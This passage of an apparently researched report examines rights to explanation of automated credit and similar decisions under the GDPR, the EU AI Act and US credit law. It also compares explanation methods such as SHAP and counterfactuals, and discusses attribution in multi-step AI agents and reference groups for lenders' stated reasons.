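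Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws to reduce companies' costs, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). AK Europa (2026), which opposes the change, writes that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban on fully automated decisions and make such decisions easier. The digital rights network EDRi noted with approval in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22.

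On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed their position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a simplification of the rules. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. The outcome matters for explanations too, because Article 15(1)(h) refers to the decisions covered by Article 22. If an amendment took some automated decisions out of Article 22, the people affected could lose their right to an explanation even if Article 15 did not change.

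## The EU AI Act: a right to explanation and the records behind it

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions, so it may not help an applicant if an employee genuinely weighs each case. Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act also covers decisions that people make with the help of an AI system. But the Act's duties to document these systems and log what they do take effect later than Article 86, and it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on the article yet.

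### Who can ask, and for what

The European Commission's text of *Article 86* requires that the decision have legal effects or a similarly significant impact, and that the person consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must also rest on the output of a system in Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses including employment, education and credit scoring. The article excludes critical infrastructure, one of the listed uses.

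The person has to ask the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, rather than the provider that developed it. A lender that bought its model may be unable to see the weights, which would rule out LRP. It could still compute SHAP scores or counterfactuals, which only require running the model.

An Austrian ministry commissioned *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for businesses by the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center. The manual covers cases like CK's refused phone contract. According to the manual, a credit agency will probably count as a deployer if its score is used to prepare another company's decision, so CK could probably turn to the agency for an explanation. But this applies only if the agency used an AI system, and the manual describes the line between AI systems and simple algorithms as unclear. A formula that weights a few facts equally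 might fall outside the Act.

The deployer has to explain the role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, reads this narrowly, taking the role to be where the system's output entered the procedure and how much it decided, and the main elements to be the substance of the human decision. On this reading, the deployer does not have to explain how the system produced its output. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), asks for a much fuller explanation that covers the system's purpose, the specific data used and how they led to the outcome, so that consumers can recognise a violation of their rights.

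The narrow reading works if a loan officer weighs a score against payslips and a conversation with the applicant. It works badly if the lender refuses everyone below a threshold, because the score alone then determines the decision. An explanation of the decision's main elements would have to include what lowered the score, or the applicant would learn only that it was too low.

### Overlap with other EU rights

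Under Article 86(3), the right to an explanation applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it elsewhere. The GDPR already provides it for solely automated decisions. AlgoSoc, a research programme that commented before the EU adopted the Act, found the new right more explicit than the GDPR's, but people who must rely on the GDPR instead don't benefit from that wording.

For consumer loans, Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 lets consumers obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation if the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. Because the assessment only has to involve such processing, a lender cannot avoid this duty by adding a human reviewer. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable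 Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that Article 86 of the AI Act does not apply to credit scoring.

Mahale treats credit scoring as clearly covered by Article 86, but admits to not having analysed how the article interacts with the GDPR. For consumer loans, Górski's view is more convincing, because the directive already provides much the same explanation. But the words "to the extent" suggest that Article 86 still provides any part of the right missing from the other laws. An applicant might therefore use it to ask what role the system played in the lender's procedure, which the directive does not mention separately. The article probably matters more outside consumer credit, for example when a manager rejects a job applicant after looking at an AI system's ranking.

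### Whether the right already applies

The Act's main provisions were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Just before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems in Annex III now follow this timetable.

| Provision | Start date |
|---|---|
| Explanation for affected people (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
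| Investigation of serious incidents (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 |
| Classification as high-risk (Article 6) | 2 December 2027 |
| Technical documentation and logging (Articles 11 and 12) | 2 December 2027 |
| Authorities' access to logs (Article 21) | 2 December 2027 |

The first date comes from Article 113, which sets 2 August 2026 as the general date and lists the exceptions. The exceptions don't include Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so Mahale treats Article 86 as a right that people have had since August 2026.

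Law firms describe the timetable differently. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says that obligations for providers and deployers of Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027. This is correct for the postponed duties in Chapter III, but the piece doesn't discuss Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation.

Two other provisions cast more doubt on Mahale's reading. Article 86 concerns high-risk systems, but the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A possible reply is that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is already published.

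Article 111(2) raises a harder problem. As amended, it applies the Act to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the postponed date in December 2027 only if the design of those systems changes significantly from that date onwards. A system that refuses an applicant today is already in service and cannot yet have met that condition. Read literally, the provision leaves applicants without a claim under Article 86 until December 2027, and possibly for as long as the lender keeps the same design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

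This result is odd, because the August 2026 date would then have no practical effect for Article 86. The regulation's preamble also describes the grace period mainly as permission to sell further units of a product without new certification, and Cooley, another law firm, summarises it the same way. A court could therefore limit the grace period to product requirements and let people demand explanations now. But the operative text refers to the whole Act, and a preamble can't override it. Mahale is right about Article 113, but the text doesn't support the claim that the right already applies.

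Enforcement is also uncertain. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which reviews the amended timetable, found that several member states had not yet appointed authorities to supervise certain AI systems. Until a court rules on Article 111(2), a borrower who is refused credit would do better to rely on the GDPR or the national law that implements the credit directive.

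### Asking before the records exist

If a court did accept a claim now, the lender could describe the system's role without special records, because it knows from its own procedure whether an employee reviews the scores. Explaining what lowered one applicant's score is harder. A SHAP calculation needs the recorded inputs, the version of the model that made the decision and the background data. A counterfactual needs only the inputs and the model version.

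If the lender refused someone in October 2026, retrained the model in January and kept no copy of the old one, it could only explain what the new model would have done. That explanation might be quite different, as the earlier experiments with retrained models showed. The applicant couldn't tell that the explanation came from a different model, and an authority couldn't rerun the model that made the decision.

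For the 16 months between the two start dates, the Act gives people a right to an explanation but does not oblige anyone to keep the records needed to check it. A lender may still keep them for its own purposes or because financial regulations require it.

The gap will not close completely in December 2027. Mahale points out that Article 12 requires logs detailed enough to identify risks and monitor the system, but does not require enough detail to reconstruct an individual decision. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies for a logging standard, but specified only that it must cover everything in Article 12. A draft was open for comment until August 2026. It may contain the missing detail, but it is not public.

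The short storage period for logs is another problem. Providers must keep the technical documentation, which describes how the system works in general, for ten years. But providers and deployers need to keep the logs, which record what happened in a particular case, for only six months unless other rules require longer. If someone challenges a refusal after seven months, the lender may still have the documentation but have lawfully deleted the logs for that decision.

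### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

A lender that has kept all its records still has to choose an explanation method. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to turn this choice into a calculation. They assessed ten methods, each mentioned in at least 10 of 30 recent surveys. All ten work on any kind of model, so LRP is not among them. They scored each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, and a legal expert on the team worked out which properties each part of the Act requires.

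They read Article 86 as requiring an explanation that includes only features that influenced the output, misses none of them, stays stable under small changes and is short. Resistance to manipulation counts half. They group the properties into faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Within a group, the score is

Σ λₛ × mark(s) / Σ λₛ,

where λₛ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial one. The marks are first divided by 5. The final score is the plain average of the three groups. For example, SHAP has marks of 4 for both stability and resistance to manipulation, so its robustness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.8.

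The table applies this formula to the published marks. RuleSHAP approximates the model with a set of rules weighted using SHAP. CEM searches for minimal sets of features whose presence or absence supports a decision, and DiCE generates several counterfactuals.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Article 86 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
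| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranked first for the Act's rules on technical documentation and on information for deployers. Sovrano and colleagues caution that the scores only compare these ten methods with one another and do not prove compliance. The researchers used ChatGPT to draft the first set of marks, then changed every one after reviewing the literature.

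SHAP's lead depends heavily on its full marks for including every relevant feature and no irrelevant ones. The researchers reserve these marks for exact Shapley values, but the zero-score model and the example of two features that always agree showed that even exact values can omit relevant features and include irrelevant ones. If both marks were 3 instead of 5, SHAP's total would drop to 0.67, just behind Anchors. RuleSHAP might lose marks too, since the researchers marked it by comparison with SHAP. Their sensitivity test changed the legal weights by up to 0.2 and did not change the ranking, but it did not vary the marks.

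Stability is also a doubtful criterion for counterfactuals, because two different counterfactuals can both be true, and a lender can confirm each by running the model once. DiCE still gets the lowest mark because it can return different counterfactuals on each run. When SHAP's main features differ between runs, an applicant has no comparable way to check which list to believe.

The calculation also assumes that Article 86 requires an account of how the model reached its output. On Mahale's narrow reading, even a perfectly faithful list of SHAP values might not satisfy the article, because it wouldn't show what the loan officer did with the model's score.

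### Reasons instead of attributions

Górski considers such methods the wrong starting point for consumers. The parties to a court case expect the judge to give reasons that connect the facts with the law, not to disclose which neurons fired during deliberation. Similarly, a consumer who has been refused needs a justification, which attributions don't provide.

In Górski's credit-scoring example, an explanation might be that an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection. The applicant can't tell from this figure why age should count or what they can do about it. Górski compares the bank to a Polish court that consults an expert. The court isn't bound by the expert's opinion and can't justify a judgment merely by saying that the expert decided. Likewise, a bank should set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and show how they lead to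 the refusal, rather than just point to a score.

The Consumer Credit Directive supports this view. It requires lenders to explain the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic, and it gives consumers a right to express their point of view, for which they need arguments. They can argue, for example, that a lender did not meet Article 18(3), which requires the assessment to be based on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, as far as this is necessary and proportionate.

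In the previous section's invented example, CK's district lowered her credit score by five points relative to the average customer. If a lender used that score to decide on a loan, she could ask whether a district counts as a financial or economic circumstance. An attribution from SHAP doesn't resolve that question, but without one, or at least a list of the data used, she might never learn that the score depended on her district.

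A justification on its own can also misstate why the model reached its decision. A judge's written reasons have to support the judgment, and a higher court can examine them. A lender could write a persuasive letter about an applicant's high debts even though the model had refused her because of her district and had approved others with higher debts. Rerunning the model with lower debts, or with another district, would expose this. Górski suggests that language models might eventually draft the justifications, with expert rules to guard against invented facts. That would make such checks even more important.

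Górski would allow technical methods to be used internally, with a person turning their results into something a consumer can act on. The claim that technical explanations alone amount to "regulatory fiction" rests partly on studies in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret text highlighted by LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM. These studies show that raw output is a poor explanation for lay readers, but they did not test whether a written justification helps people contest decisions more successfully.

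### When an agent decides in several steps

The examples so far involve one model that turns one set of inputs into a score. A lender might instead use an agent, a program in which a language model works through several steps, such as looking up a credit record and calling other software. LRP for transformers can trace the text a model writes at one step back to the words it read, but it does not show how the outcome would have changed if an earlier step had gone differently.

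Mahale illustrates the difficulty with a constructed chain of four steps. Each of the first three produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The second of them is a retrieval, r, while the first and third are inert, meaning that they cannot affect the outcome. The last step is a tool call, t, which copies r with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite. The outcome is

y = ½r + ½t.

In the run to be explained, r and t are both 1, so y is 1.

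One way to measure a step's effect is to redraw its action, then redraw each later action given what came before, and compare the average outcome with the actual one. When the retrieval is redrawn, r and t each average ½, so the average outcome is ½ and the effect is −0.50. The first inert step appears to have the same effect, but only because it comes before the retrieval, which is therefore redrawn too.

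The second way is to redraw the step but keep the later steps' original random draws. Redrawing the first inert step then changes nothing. Redrawing the retrieval gives 0 half the time. The tool call copied the retrieval in the original run, so it copies it again, and the outcome drops to 0 in those cases. The average outcome is therefore ½, and the effect is still −0.50.

| Step | Effect if later steps decide afresh | Effect if later steps keep their random draws |
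|---|---|---|
| First inert step | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Second inert step | −0.05 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The second measure gives an inert step zero on every run of this chain, but a zero doesn't prove that a step is inert. In about one run in ten, the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval. The tool call then always offsets a change in the retrieval, so y is ½ whether r is 0 or 1, and the retrieval's effect is zero. If the tool call stayed fixed, redrawing the retrieval would change the outcome by 0.25 on average. As in the zero-score model, two real effects cancel out, but here only because both paths have equal weight. Mahale kept the equal weights as the worst case for the second measure.

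Even with a good measure, a lender still has to decide which question to ask. Mahale compared the second measure with a rule from earlier work by Jaineet Shah for finding the point at which the outcome was settled. Shah's rule identified the tool call in all 60 runs, while the second measure identified the retrieval in 52. Both answers are defensible, so the lender has to say which question it is answering.

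To apply the second measure to a past decision, an analyst must replay the run with one step changed and keep the model and its random choices otherwise the same. Ordinary logs rarely make this possible. Mahale cites a test in which a language model answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, a setting that should always pick the most likely token. It gave 80 different answers because server load affected the calculations. The list below gives the main records needed for a replay.

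| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Order of the steps, with their inputs and outputs | reconstructs the run that needs explaining |
| Fixed rule that turns the last step into a decision | keeps the decision rule from adding its own variation |
| Key from which each random draw was generated | lets later steps keep their original draws |
| Probabilities from which the model drew each token | keeps the replay close to the original once the text changes |
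| Model version, software and hardware | separates the agent's behaviour from the machine's |
| Outside data as the agent read them | prevents later database changes from affecting the replay |
| List of tools with irreversible effects | stops the replay from, say, paying out a loan again |

Of the items in the record, the token probabilities take up the most storage. They matter because the same random draw can select a different token once an earlier step has changed the text. In a test with 32 possible tokens, where the change shifted about 18% of the probability, reusing the draw alone gave the same token 41% of the time. A method that also used the stored probabilities gave the same token 82% of the time.

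Mahale tested these calculations on artificial chains and probabilities, not on a working agent. An experiment on a real regulated system has been specified in detail but not run, so nobody knows how often real agents would produce such misleading effects. The proposed records go well beyond Article 12, which does not require logging each step's contribution. If different companies run the model, the search and the decision tool, the Act requires each to keep only the logs it controls, so they would also need a shared identifier to reconstruct one applicant's case.

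## United States credit law: the stated reasons for a refusal

In 1976 Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) to require lenders to give reasons for a refusal. The duty is the same whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision, whereas in the EU a borrower's right to an explanation depends partly on how far the lender automated it.

### What the applicant receives

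The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. A lender that refuses a loan, closes an account or declines to raise a credit limit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on these notices, the lender has 30 days to notify her after her application is complete, and listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

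Under the commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The lender doesn't have to justify the refusal. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. It must list "age of automobile" if that was a reason, even if the applicant can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan.

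*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that neither the statutes nor the regulation defines a principal reason well. This matters little when a lender automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, because the commentary requires the lender to disclose that specific factor. Identifying the principal reasons is harder when a score adds up many factors and none is decisive alone.

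### Choosing the main reason on a simple scorecard

For credit scores, the commentary describes two acceptable methods. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with a reference group's average and picks the factors with the largest shortfalls. The group can be all applicants, or only those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to those of either.

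Suppose a credit score equals the applicant's years of credit history plus half the applicant's income in thousands of dollars, and the pass mark is 35. An applicant with 2 years of history and an income of $30,000 scores 2 + 15 = 17.

| Reference group | Average history | Average income | Average score | Shortfall in history | Shortfall in income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 10 years | $40,000 | 30 | 8 | 5 |
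| Applicants who just passed | 8 years | $54,000 | 35 | 6 | 12 |
| All approved applicants | 11 years | $60,000 | 41 | 9 | 15 |

Her credit history is the main problem when she is compared with all applicants, but her income is when she is compared with either group of successful applicants. The main reason depends on the baseline even though the model is linear and fully known. The commentary expressly allows the methods in the first two rows, so the lender could put either reason first.

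Each shortfall is a weight times a distance from the baseline, which is the formula for attribution on a linear model. SHAP would produce the same numbers with the opposite sign if its background data came from the same group. A more sophisticated attribution method therefore wouldn't settle which reason comes first.

The lender could list both factors here, but if a model has twenty factors and the notice has room for four, the choice of group can determine which factors the applicant never learns about. Suppose a clerk had typed 2 years instead of 20. The applicant's correct score would be 35, enough to pass, but a notice that listed only income would give her no reason to check the faulty entry.

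### From attribution scores to reason codes

Lenders often state their reasons in standard phrases called reason codes. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) gives examples from the appendix to Regulation B, such as "limited credit experience". On a traditional scorecard, each factor has its own points, so a lender can see directly where an applicant fell short. A neural network has no such points, so the lender needs an attribution method to give each factor a score.

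Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the stated reasons in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), the procedure first groups related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as "credit history" for several measures of past borrowing. It then calculates each factor's Shapley value, using one approved profile as the baseline, and gives the factors with the largest contributions as the reasons.

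If the profile is fixed and there are few enough factors to compute exact values, the procedure avoids the variation between runs that affects KernelSHAP, but the lender still has to choose the profile.

Shanklin and colleagues judge the procedure by the purposes of the notice. One purpose is to discourage discrimination by making lenders give their reasons. Another is to show applicants where they fell short, so they can improve their applications or correct errors. Shapley values can serve the second purpose badly when factors interact.

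In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of default and the chance of no default.) Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 equally, giving the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice.

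Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not always work either. Suppose a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would give neither factor any weight. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how lenders should rank interacting factors.

They are firmer about the baseline, favouring a profile close to the approval line because a notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her. The Wells Fargo procedure permits this, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every predictor. An applicant compared with that profile may learn how she differs from a very strong borrower rather than from one who was only just approved, which is the comparison she needs.

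### Different reasons for the same refusal

Many different applicants only just pass, so a lender that explains a refusal by comparison with one of them must still choose which one. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much this choice matters. They simulated credit records for which they knew every applicant's true risk of default, and trained a model made of many small decision trees. The model refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. In each of five repetitions, they explained 400 refusals by comparing each refused applicant with 50 others who had only just passed.

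They chose those 50 either by drawing a general sample of people who just passed or by taking the ones most similar to the applicant, judged by how often the trees sorted them into the same leaf. Switching from the general sample to the most similar people changed the main reason for 32% of refused applicants. Keeping the general sample but replacing the model's estimates with the true risks changed it for only about 7%. In this simulation, agreeing on a reference group would have done more to settle the main reason than making the model's estimates perfect.

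The table shows the contributions to one refused applicant's excess risk, in log-odds. The researchers chose this case because the shift was unusually large.

| Factor | Compared with a general sample | Compared with similar applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Credit cards and other revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Age of credit file | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| All other factors | −0.44 | +0.01 |
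| Total (differences due to rounding) | 1.76 | 1.75 |

She had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of her revolving credit limit. When she was compared with the general sample, missed payments came first among the reasons, because that group also used 53% on average but only about half of its members had missed a payment. Revolving credit came first in the comparison with the similar group, whose members had all missed a payment but used only 27% of their limits. Both groups had just passed, so both comparisons explain what separated her from successful applicants.

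The age of her credit file shows how an accurate reason can mislead. Her oldest account was more than 24 years old, and the researchers had designed the simulation so that an older file meant more risk for heavy users of credit. If a lender's notice listed "length of credit history", nearly any reader would assume that hers was too short. The lender would not have to correct this impression, because the commentary doesn't require lenders to say how a factor counted.

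The age of her file also said almost nothing about whether she would default. Sudjianto and Burakov measure this with conditional weight of evidence:

log-odds of default given the whole record − log-odds given the record without that factor.

If people whose records are otherwise the same default 10% of the time, and the factor raises this to 20%, the odds of default rise from 1/9 to 1/4. This multiplies the odds by 2.25, which has a natural logarithm of 0.81. For the age of this applicant's file, the logarithm was only 0.04, although the file's age contributed 0.40 to the gap between her score and the general sample's.

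Sudjianto and Burakov stress that this measure cannot replace the reasons on a notice, which have to explain the score. The measure is closer to what someone contesting a refusal needs, because it concerns the risk and not just the model. But lenders don't know the true risks, and small effects were hard to estimate accurately even in the simulation. The simulation also cannot show how often the choice of reference group changes the reasons real lenders give.

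### The CFPB's guidance and its withdrawal

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders must give reasons for a refusal even when they use complex algorithms. A lender may not use an algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand its own model is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB wrote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The word "approximate" fits LIME better than exact Shapley values.

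Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), lenders may not simply tick the nearest reason on the checklist in the agency's sample forms if it doesn't accurately and specifically identify why they refused credit. If a lender using a model refused an applicant because of her profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency said the withdrawal was not necessarily final, but that it should not enforce or rely on the documents while reviewing them. It said it wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It also said it was cutting its enforcement to what statutes require, and that it saw no good reason for anyone to have relied on non-binding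 documents. The CFPB's web page for the 2023 circular now carries only a note that the content has been archived.

The CFPB claimed that much of its guidance was inconsistent with the statutes, but it raised no specific objection to either circular. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, therefore goes slightly too far in its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) when it says that the notice doesn't question the content of any of the documents.

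Since the withdrawal, ECOA, Regulation B and the official commentary still require accurate and specific reasons, with no exception for complex models. But lenders no longer have an explicit instruction to validate post-hoc explanations, and the CFPB is less likely to check whether they do. Other federal agencies and the states can still act against lenders, and applicants can sue.

It is uncertain how a court would judge reasons based on attribution. The 2022 circular relied on court decisions from 1983 and 2004, before SHAP existed, and cited no case about such reasons. A court might have to decide whether a notice is accurate when using another defensible reference group would have put a different reason first.

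### Discrimination and the 2026 changes

In April 2026, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the "effects test" from the regulation but left the section on notices and its commentary unchanged. The test had allowed people to challenge a neutral policy because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The CFPB now says that ECOA prohibits neutral criteria only if a lender designed or applied them as proxies, intending to favour or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic.

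This makes an accurate reason less useful to someone who suspects discrimination. In the SHAP section's example, a model used only an applicant's district, but all the minority applicants lived there. A notice that listed the district would have given them a starting point for a challenge based on the difference in outcomes. Under the new rule, they would also need evidence of the lender's intent, which no attribution method can provide.

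The change may not last, because the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations challenged it in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a second rule, issued in May 2026, dropped the reasons for refusals from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans. This data could have helped regulators see whether a lender gave different reasons to similar businesses.

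### A short reason without the means to check it

US lenders must give refused applicants a short list of reasons within weeks, often without the applicant having to ask. CK, who was refused a phone contract in Austria, had to fight for years over her explanation. An inaccurate list breaches Regulation B even if the refusal was right, so a lender that invents reasons takes a legal risk.

The applicant cannot tell whether the list of reasons is accurate, because the lender doesn't have to include her recorded data, the model's calculation or the reference group. The lender could therefore choose the reference group that produces the list it prefers.

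An accurate reason also doesn't give the applicant grounds to overturn the refusal. On the simple scorecard, an income of $66,000 would have been enough, but a notice that gives "income" as the reason doesn't include that figure or show whether the pass mark is reasonable. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* reports criticism that these notices are rarely actionable or consumer-friendly. A lender can meet its duty to explain even if its model greatly overestimates her risk, because the reasons it gives only have to be the real reasons for its decision.

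The notice is most useful for contesting a refusal if it happens to list a factor that the lender recorded wrongly. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. The applicant with 20 years of credit history could then find the mistyped 2 in her record, whichever reason the bank had listed first.
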